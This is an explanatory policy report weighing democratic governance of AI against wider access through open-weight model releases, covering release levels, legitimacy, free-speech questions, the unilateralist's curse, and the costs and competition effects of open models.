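# Democratic Governance of AI and Wider Access to AI Models: When the Two Conflict

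## What "open" and "democratic" mean for AI models

"Democratising AI" refers to two different aims. One is wider access, which means more people can use, study, adapt or build on AI models. The other is democratic governance, which means the people AI affects make the decisions about it or can hold those who do to account. The two often go together, but they diverge when a public with a real say would rather keep a model out of general circulation, or when a company releases a model to everyone without consulting the public. The words "open" and "democratic" each have several meanings, so this report defines them before discussing the conflict.

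### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it, and an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned, and a computer can use them to answer questions without going back to the training data.

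Such files are easy to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder, because each step of the calculation uses about 104 billion of the weights, and doing that at a useful speed takes servers full of specialised chips. Much smaller models run on a home computer.

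Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples so that it learns a specialism, a language or a style. This costs far less than training from scratch because the expensive training is already done. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the developer deliberately added, such as refusing dangerous requests.

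Most people use AI models over the internet, without downloading the weights. The provider's computers run the model and send back the answer, an arrangement called hosted access. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. A host can log what users do, turn some of them away, cap their usage, replace the model or withdraw it. The developer can do none of this to a copy of the weights that somebody has downloaded.

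Moonshot's experience in July 2026 shows the practical difference. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot had promised to release the weights later that month, which would let other organisations host the model on their own machines and modify it.

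### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have more options than making a model open or closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged these options in six levels, based on releases from 2018 to 2022. She wrote the paper at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, still recommends her scheme over a two-way split because "open" models differ in their licences, running costs and access to training data.

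| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access; perhaps no knowledge that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher, as first announced |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens step by step | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October to November 2026 |
| Hosted | A website or app to type into | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
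| Downloadable | The weights | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, 2022 |

Companies do keep fully closed models, but current examples are hard to give because outsiders can't see them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, cautions that laboratories may have reached the best public scores earlier with private models.

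Unlike hosted access, an application programming interface (API) lets a developer's own program send requests to the model, which makes large-scale testing practical. Some providers also offer fine-tuning through the API without releasing the weights. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

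Staged release is more a schedule for widening access than a level of access. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and released the full weights by 4 November, as Kimi's announcement had promised. Solaiman writes that the time between stages is for monitoring malicious use and studying possible harms, and she estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Moonshot's release was staged, but twelve days left little time for this work.

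A developer can also gate a model, giving access only to people it has approved. A gate on a hosted model is enforceable because the host can revoke an account. A gate on a download is much harder to enforce, since an approved user can pass the file on and the developer may never find out. Solaiman still thinks it has some value as a barrier. Across the whole range, she finds that the more a developer releases, the better outsiders can audit and study the model, but the less the developer can control what happens with it.

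The bottom two rows of the table show the difference between open-weight and open-source AI. Solaiman separates access to the model from the material outsiders need to analyse its risks (the training data, how the developer chose it, test results) and the material they need to replicate it (the training code, the settings, a technical paper). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer releases the rest. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, comes with what others need to study, modify and rebuild the model. Someone with only the weights can run and fine-tune the model, but cannot inspect its training data or repeat the training.

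Amazon (2026) calls Ergo an "open-weights" model, which is the narrower term. Many writers use terms more loosely. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) announce a breakout period for "open source AI", citing the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 as examples.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

"Democratising" is even looser. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies used the word in four senses: the democratisation of use, development, profits and governance.

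Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, as when people spoke of democratising 3D printers. Microsoft said that it wanted to take AI out of the "ivory towers and make it accessible to all". A cheap hosted service with a simple interface can achieve this without giving users the model's weights, though in some regions a better internet connection would do more to widen use.

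Democratising development means helping more people to design, build and adapt AI systems. Access to the model itself matters a good deal for this, though Seger and colleagues also list computing power, education, and tools that let people build models without programming. Their example of coordinated effort is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than a thousand volunteers developed it over a year, with funding from the French government.

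Profits are the third thing that companies promise to share. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the West Coast of the United States. Taxation or philanthropy could spread that value. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves in advance to give away a meaningful part of any enormous profits, such as annual profits above 1% of world economic output. Seger's *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, a plain-language version of the paper, widens this category from profits to benefits.

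Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared. The methods include legislation, referendums, public hearings and citizens' assemblies. Seger and colleagues hope these methods will make decisions legitimate even to people who wanted a different result, because a fair and authorised process produced them. They do not expect the methods to produce agreement.

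Democratising the use, development or profits of AI means distributing them more widely. Governance concerns who makes the decisions, which does not settle how much access there should be. Democracies often impose restrictions, and Seger mentions speed limits, limits on owning firearms and controls on medicines.

The paper's example of AI tools for drug discovery shows how these meanings can conflict. Few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers have much use for such tools, and a malicious user could, with little effort, use one to find toxins for chemical weapons. Suppose that a citizens' assembly hears the evidence and decides that only licensed laboratories may run them, and that a legislature enacts the decision. AI governance has become more democratic, but AI use and development have become less so, since most people can no longer run the tools or build on them. The benefits need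 not shrink as much, because the medicines that the licensed laboratories discover can still go to anyone who needs them.

Wider access can also conflict with democratic governance when a company releases a model without giving the public a say. In 2022, Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said the company trusted people and the community, as opposed to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger finds this ironic, because one company decided by itself that everybody should have a tool that can make art but also damaging fake pictures of real people.

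Restricting access is not necessarily democratic either. A company that keeps its weights private has also made that decision alone, and a government order limiting a model's release counts as democratic governance only to the extent that the people it affects had some control over it. Seger and colleagues argue that the four meanings sometimes conflict and, more strongly, that governance takes precedence over the other three.

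### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

The release of AI models became a public controversy with GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. In 2019 the company published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while its staff and outside partners studied the risks. Some researchers objected, and others have since recommended the method. In Solaiman's timeline, developers limited access to their language models more often after GPT-2. OpenAI offered its successor, GPT-3, only through an API. Large companies kept most of their strongest models closed, while language models with fewer than six billion weights generally stayed closer to fully open.

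Several more open releases followed in 2022 and 2023, and the weights of two of the models leaked. BLOOM came out fully open, as planned, and Meta let researchers download a large language model, OPT-175B. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted launch. In February 2023 Meta restricted the weights of LLaMA, its next language model, to academics and others it approved case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Within about a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network. Meta later adopted a policy of releasing open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defence of the policy in July 2024.

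Chinese developers then took the lead in open-weight models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the release proved expensive training gave closed developers no lasting advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the lead that closed models still held at the end of 2026. Cloutier and colleagues judge that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 could handle many of the programming tasks for which customers had been paying Anthropic. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

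By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. When Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, updated its main index in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led among models whose weights were already public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than both, a week before its weights were released. On 3 December Raschka compared the leaders on the firm's Progress Index, which tracks models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Ergo beat Kimi by 65.4 to 58.6 on Amazon's own unpublished programming tests, but Kimi did better on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon listed beside them. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score of 337 about three months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on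 cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag in cybersecurity.

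## Does a public decision to restrict outrank wider access?

### The argument for putting governance first

Seger and colleagues reach their conclusion that governance takes precedence over wider access in three steps:

1. Access to a technology is neither good nor bad in itself. It is good so far as it serves the interests and values of the people the technology affects.
2. Those people will weigh the risks and benefits differently, so a fair process in which they or their representatives take part should settle whether wider access serves them.
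3. If that process favours restriction, then restriction is what "democratising AI" calls for, and wider access has to give way.

The same argument can also support wider access. If a citizens' assembly (a randomly chosen group of members of the public) heard the evidence and wanted a company to publish its model's weights, publication would be the democratic outcome, and a company that refused would be overriding the public.

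The second step does not clearly follow from the first, because people do not always choose what serves their interests. An assembly may hear every side and still misjudge how dangerous a model is. In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) asked Seger to defend the idea that wider access gets its value from democratic decision-making. Seger doubted that the paper was meant to go quite that far. In her view, what matters is how well a decision serves the people it affects, and there are many ways to find that out. Deciding how to sell water bottles, for example, does not require a global panel. She also did not think democratic governance was good in itself, since the drawbacks of a full public process can outweigh its benefits.

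On this more modest view, the case for a public process depends on the stakes. It is strong for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because releasing them can affect many people who never chose to use them and can harm some groups much more than others.

The argument leaves open what a developer should do before the public has decided anything, which is the usual situation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) stresses that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Publishing now therefore takes away the public's chance to restrict the model later, while a developer that waits can still publish. This is a good reason to wait if a public decision is on its way, but not to wait indefinitely, because a pause with no end date is also a restriction that no public has chosen.

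Wider access can also improve the public's decision. Filan suggested that ChatGPT had taught people what language models can do, and so what rules they might want. Seger agreed, and recalled her parents suddenly texting her questions about AI. Most people can learn this from a hosted model without the weights, though researchers who want to check a developer's safety claims may well need them.

### Medicines, nuclear weapons and laboratories

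Seger and colleagues compare restrictions on AI models with three that societies already accept: legal limits on certain medicines, treaty limits on nuclear weapons, and the regulation of laboratories that hold hazardous materials. These examples show that a democracy can limit access to something and remain a democracy. They are less useful for working out how to limit access to AI, because each relies on a physical bottleneck that a downloaded file lacks.

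Prescription rules work because factories make every dose and pharmacies dispense it. A regulator can also recall a medicine it should not have approved. The host of a closed model has similar control, but after a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can supply everyone else.

Nuclear weapons need scarce material and large plants that inspectors can find. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, notes that their risks would be far harder to control, at least by acceptable means, if they were easier to make. Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium in that it takes big, expensive, visible data centres. But Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, so a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $100,000 by then. A restriction that works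 by controlling computing power therefore only delays wider access, and the public needs to know what the delay is for. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its benefits, since many people can gain from access to a model but hardly anyone gains from private ownership of a nuclear weapon.

The laboratory comparison fits best before a model is released. A state can license a laboratory, vet its staff and require it to contain what it studies, and a developer can keep a model on its own computers and admit only approved researchers. Pathogens and models can both escape, although a pathogen multiplies unaided and a model file spreads only when people copy it. LLaMA spread beyond its approved users within about a week of Meta giving them access.

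*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues) offers two more comparisons: a toy laboratory sold in the 1950s that let children measure the radioactivity of real uranium, and the 3D-printed gun. The gun is the closest match of all the comparisons because the thing to restrict is a digital design that people can copy. But a gun design has one use, while a model that could help an attacker may also write software, translate letters and tutor students, so restricting the model deprives the public of much more. Together, the comparisons support restricting a specific dangerous model before release, but they give little support to a general ban on open weights or to a ban after publication.

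### Five questions about legitimacy

The argument for putting governance first needs a fair process, so a restriction gains authority from it only if the process was in fact fair. Seger and colleagues look for legitimacy in people's acceptance of the process, but acceptance is an imperfect sign of fairness, because a government can win it by keeping its reasons secret. Five questions about the process are more informative:

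1. Who decided? It might be a legislature, a citizens' assembly, a regulator, a minister or a chief executive. What matters is whether the people affected chose the decision-makers, or could have been among them.
2. On what authority? A constitution or a statute may give a body power over the release of AI models. A body that stretches an old power to cover a new subject has a weaker claim.
3. With what public reasons? Outsiders should be able to see what harm the decision-makers expected, on what evidence, and why a milder measure would not do. If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, independent reviewers can still examine it.
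4. After hearing whom? The people affected include the developer, users, researchers and likely victims of misuse, and some of them live abroad.
5. With what appeal or reversal? A developer may be able to go to court, a legislature may repeal the rule, or the rule may expire unless someone renews it.

These questions apply to companies as much as to governments. Stability AI publicly explained why it released Stable Diffusion but could not reverse the release, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can change its decision later.

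The answers cannot be combined into a score. An elected legislature might hear every side and pass a rule that allows no appeal, while a minister might act alone under a rule that lapses after sixty days. Legitimacy gives people who disagree with a decision a reason to comply while they try to change it, but it does not make the decision correct.

### Access as a right

Filan put the most basic objection to Seger, which is that people can vote away the rights of minorities. If access to AI models is a right, a majority that restricts it may act democratically in the narrow sense and still do wrong.

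The answer depends on what democracy means. *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, by Masley, contrasts a democracy whose norms restrain the majority with a "homogenizing" one that discovers the majority's values and pushes everyone else to go along. In the first kind, a Christian majority does not make others attend church. Seger and colleagues favor the first kind, since they count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes. A restriction that violates a basic right would therefore fail their test, however many people voted for it. This preserves their argument, but the dispute then becomes whether access to a model's weights is such a right.

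The question is most developed in the United States, where the First Amendment protects free speech. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, recounts the nearest precedent. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to share an encryption program he had written. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission first, which it refused for both the source code and his academic paper about the program. He sued, and a district court held that both were speech.

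Like Bernstein's code, weights can be published and copied. But programmers write source code in a language that other programmers read, whereas weights are produced automatically and mean nothing to a reader. This difference matters because of a February 2026 ruling on New Jersey's attempt to stop Defense Distributed from sharing designs for 3D-printed guns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the federal appeals court agreed that code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not shown that its files expressed anything. The court added, in a passage quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026), that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate coders' freedom of expression.

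Legal commentators have not settled how this affects model weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections anyway. Courts have required American governments that license speech to set clear standards, decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. Those protections would also help address the questions about reasons and appeal, even in a country with no First Amendment.

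A right to free speech would mainly protect the developer who wants to publish. The person who wants to run a model at home has a different interest, which is privacy and the ability to think and write without a company or an official watching. How much a restriction harms that interest depends on what it leaves available. A ban on all private use of AI would be a severe intrusion, while a six-month delay in releasing one frontier model's weights would be a slight one if people could still download hundreds of other models. The objection therefore defeats a restriction based only on majority preference, but not necessarily one that is based on evidence of serious harm and takes away no more than it must.

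### Tools that rulers and companies do not control

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026) that open weights are a check on power. He imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, her government can demand them, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, her questions stay there. She also doesn't need a credit card, which Gladstein says closed-model providers generally require and billions of people cannot get.

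Gladstein draws on two years of training activists to use AI. Some have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and others ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He thinks activists have no choice but to use AI, because authoritarian states, above all China, already use it for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale.

The dissident is a harder case for Seger and colleagues than their example of drug-discovery tools. She cannot vote out her own government, and she has no vote in the democracies that may restrict open weights, though their decision could take away her safest tool. Because that decision affects her, a process that ignores her is incomplete by Seger and colleagues' argument.

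One reply is that governments can download the same weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues list coercive surveillance of a population among the possible misuses of highly capable models. Gladstein can answer that states already have AI, so withholding open weights would deprive activists of it without taking it from the police. That seems right for a large state with its own AI industry, but it is less clear for a poor dictatorship, which might gain as much from a free model as its opponents do.

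Another reply is that a dissident needs a private model that is good enough, not the most capable one. A restriction on new frontier weights would leave her every model already in circulation. But Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. A restriction with a low threshold could cover the larger models that could run those agents.

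A government can block a site such as Hugging Face, and the site's owner can remove models from it. Gladstein himself reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has acquired the site, so he goes too far in writing that no one can stop a person from downloading a model there. Copies that people already hold are much harder to suppress. His argument strongly supports the view that the public should always be able to download some capable models. It doesn't show that developers should publish every model, since a dissident gains little from a model's ability to design a pathogen.

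### Power for the firms that keep their models closed

If a government restricts open weights, companies with closed models keep their models and lose some of their cheapest competitors. Kembery, drawing on earlier work, warns that over-regulation can centralise power in a few actors and so compromise liberal democratic values. That result would conflict with the policy's democratic justification. The companies could also spend their extra revenue on lobbying over the next restriction.

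In July 2026 this became a public dispute within the industry. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter signed by more than 150 companies, argued that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, then said that it too opposed a blanket ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies wanted regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) disputed this, claiming in its headline that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. Both accounts could be accurate, because a rule about specific risks can leave most open-weight models alone and still restrict the few that compete with the best closed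 ones.

*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) objects to both camps, and the objection has some merit. Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed the letter, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models. Published weights let many organisations run and adapt a model, but few of them could afford to train its successor. A developer that publishes one model may also keep the next private. Open weights therefore limit what companies can do with models they have already published, but have much less effect on who builds the next one.

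A public that has the power to restrict the release of a model can also regulate firms that keep their models closed. It could require them to admit independent researchers, forbid them to cut off rivals without cause, or tax their profits. Whether restriction entrenches those firms depends largely on whether it comes with such rules. A legislature that restricts open weights but imposes no obligations on closed developers protects them from competition, even if it doesn't intend to.

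### Governments that fall short of the ideal

Governments respond to lobbyists, elections and foreign rivals, and presidents and ministers sometimes act without the legislature. Most of the replies so far rest on the assumption that the public hears the evidence and decides fairly. Seger and colleagues admit that existing democratic institutions can get stuck in political disputes and that these institutions' decisions apply only within their own borders.

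*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) rejects the demand for more public participation in AI governance. Filan put several of Himmelreich's objections to Seger, including that participation takes a lot of time and knowledge and doesn't necessarily end oppression. Himmelreich also argues that democratic control should apply to the institution that uses AI. On this view, someone who worries about facial recognition should make the police accountable, which is already the job of existing democratic bodies.

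Seger accepted much of this. Experts struggle to agree on which systems are high-risk, she said, so it makes little sense to ask the general public that question, and more sense to ask how much risk is acceptable or what values a model should follow. She also agreed about the police, though she would call rules on their use of AI part of AI governance. The point about institutions is weaker for open weights, because a police force has a chief, a budget and a legislature above it, while a person who downloads a model may belong to no institution that anyone could hold to account.

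A government's restriction has the authority that Seger and colleagues describe only to the extent that the five questions about it have good answers. An order that a minister issues in secret, under a doubtful legal power and with no appeal, has very little of that authority. It may still be wise if it prevents a serious attack, but its defenders must then justify it by the harm it prevents and cannot claim that the public chose it.

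Critics of government restriction have to compare it with the likely alternative, which is usually a company deciding alone. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But a government can fine or imprison people who disobey, so it owes them more justification than a company owes its customers. Leaving the decision to each company separately would also create a problem, even if every company were careful and public-spirited.

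### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts only if the step seems beneficial, but each may misjudge it. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, and is more likely to be badly wrong in a larger group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains the parallel with auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

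In Bostrom and colleagues' model, nobody knows a step's true value, and each of N members estimates it with a random error. If the step is harmful, each member has probability p of judging it beneficial. The chance that every member holds back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one developer releases its model, after which anyone can copy it.

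| Number of developers | Chance that at least one wrongly releases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one mistaken body can block a good release. Suppose that a release would do more good than harm, that ten bodies must all approve it, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The probability that all ten approve is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one blocks the release is again about 40%. The United Nations Security Council has this structure, since any of its five permanent members can stop a resolution. A country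 that tried to prevent reckless releases by giving many agencies a veto would lose many of the benefits of AI.

If any one developer can release a model, good releases almost always happen, but so do some dangerous ones. Giving any one agency a veto prevents almost all dangerous releases, along with many good ones. Neither arrangement is safer in every case, and the choice depends on which mistake is worse and which can be corrected. Nobody can recall published weights. An agency can approve a model it blocked the year before, but people who needed the model will have gone without it in the meantime.

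A majority vote does better on both counts. If the ten developers voted and followed the result, a dangerous release would go ahead only if at least six were wrong, which has a chance of about three in a million with independent 5% errors. Real errors are not independent, however, because developers read the same research and run similar tests. Shared errors reduce both the curse and the benefit of voting. If all ten always made the same mistake at the same time, the chance of error would be 5% whether they acted separately, voted or held vetoes.

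A vote among developers would also leave their commercial motives in place. In the model, everyone acts for the common good, whereas a real developer may gain customers from a release whose risks fall on others. Bostrom and colleagues consider whether the vote should include everyone affected. They imagine a step that two of the three actors capable of taking it favour, but that almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose. They also point out that limiting the vote to those capable of acting can skew the result, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. They leave the question open, but both points support including people outside the industry.

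Where a vote is impossible, a developer can require a higher estimated benefit before it releases a model. In one version of the theoretical model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of four actors who know of one another should require an estimate one standard deviation above zero. A developer that knows several rivals have held back similar models should treat their restraint as evidence against release.

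The main objection to this caution is that mavericks and dissidents have often brought about progress against the wishes of their contemporaries, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the American war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that social pressure to conform is already strong enough. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissidents' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

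Even the essay makes an exception for areas that call for particular caution, such as sharing weapons technology, though its position is that people should argue there from specific harms and drop the general rule. A reader commented, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which suits AI developers better than whistleblowers. Ellsberg could not make his case without releasing the documents, because they were his evidence. A developer that thinks a restriction is foolish can usually publish its test results, criticise the regulator and go to court without releasing the weights.

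## What people gain from open weights

People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, or pay a company to run it for them. Paying a company is also hosted access, but any company with enough computing power can host the model, so customers do not depend on its developer. Some of the benefits claimed for open weights reach only people who have the weights themselves, while others reach anyone with an internet connection, as long as several companies host the model.

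### The industry letter of 24 July 2026

Most of the claimed benefits of open weights appear in a letter that Nvidia and other companies published while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. The companies argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for routine work. They expect more competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They also argue that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the advanced AI that attackers already use, and that outsiders can look for flaws in a model if they have its weights.

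The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. But nobody can recall released weights, so under that standard protections may come only after the first harm has occurred. The signatories also ask the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as an ordinary technique, but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

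The letter gives no measurements, and many of its signatories would profit from the policy it recommends. It had 25 signatories at launch (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined the weekend after the launch (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models. Together AI and Groq, which also signed, charge customers for running open-weight models, while signatories such as Uber and DoorDash are presumably customers who want lower prices. Six weeks after the letter, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote that he had coauthored the letter.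 He also promised that the site's users would not need Nvidia's chips.

Google and OpenAI signed even though they offer mostly closed models, so revenue doesn't explain every signature. Anthropic's absence fits its commercial interest, but it also fits the company's stated worry that nobody can revoke or update weights after release, which the letter concedes. The claims need checking against evidence from other sources.

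### Cost

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the cost of using open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It paired each open-weight model with an older closed model of about the same ability in cybersecurity and counted only the tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

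These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted access. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Customers can get prices like these without downloading anything. The comparison also leaves out the cheaper closed models.

Those matter, because open-weight models are not always the cheapest. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, listed what it cost to run the whole Artificial Analysis test suite on several models around the time of Kimi K3's release in July 2026:

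| Model | Type | Cost of the test suite | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 cost less than the best closed models but almost four times as much as Grok 4.5, a closed model that performed slightly worse. It was also the slowest of the six models. Its price per token understates its cost, because it produced about 130 million tokens in the tests, compared with 63 million for the median model.

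*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the largest estimate of possible savings, $24.8 billion for 2025. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosts. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there in 2025, although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Nagle and Yue calculated what customers would have saved by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed model they chose, then scaled the result up to the whole market.

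That figure should be discounted heavily. OpenRouter carried less than 1% of the market, and other ways of scaling up its data gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may also have had good reasons for their choice that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability. And much of the saving would be a transfer from AI companies to their customers rather than a gain to society.

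Many customers have switched since then. Open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through Vercel, a cloud company, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). AT&T's data chief said that open models had gone from 20% of the company's AI use in May to 40%, and that it was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year (The Star, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, 2026).

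Other figures suggest a much smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that only 6.1% of businesses that bought AI in July paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's figures count businesses, while those from Vercel and OpenRouter count tokens, which gives most weight to cheap work in bulk. Vercel and OpenRouter also serve software developers who can change models easily. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that closed models were used for high-value tasks and open models for high-volume, lower-value ones. Taboga estimates that use of the four leading American laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even though their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

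### Competition

Open weights put downward pressure on prices in two ways. When many companies host the same model, customers can leave any company that overcharges, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing power. Customers of closed models also gain bargaining power, because they can credibly threaten to switch to an open one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this threat can hold prices down even if nobody switches.

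The first effect depends on published weights, since only the developer and its partners can host a closed model. Closed rivals can also produce the second effect, as Grok 4.5's price suggests. Still, the largest price cut came with an open release. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

Taboga doubts that this pressure reaches the whole industry equally. Customers buy a service that includes software tools, support, reliable capacity and a contract, none of which comes with the weights. Switching is also expensive for a company that has built its systems around one provider. A large enough saving can still justify the move. The startup Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

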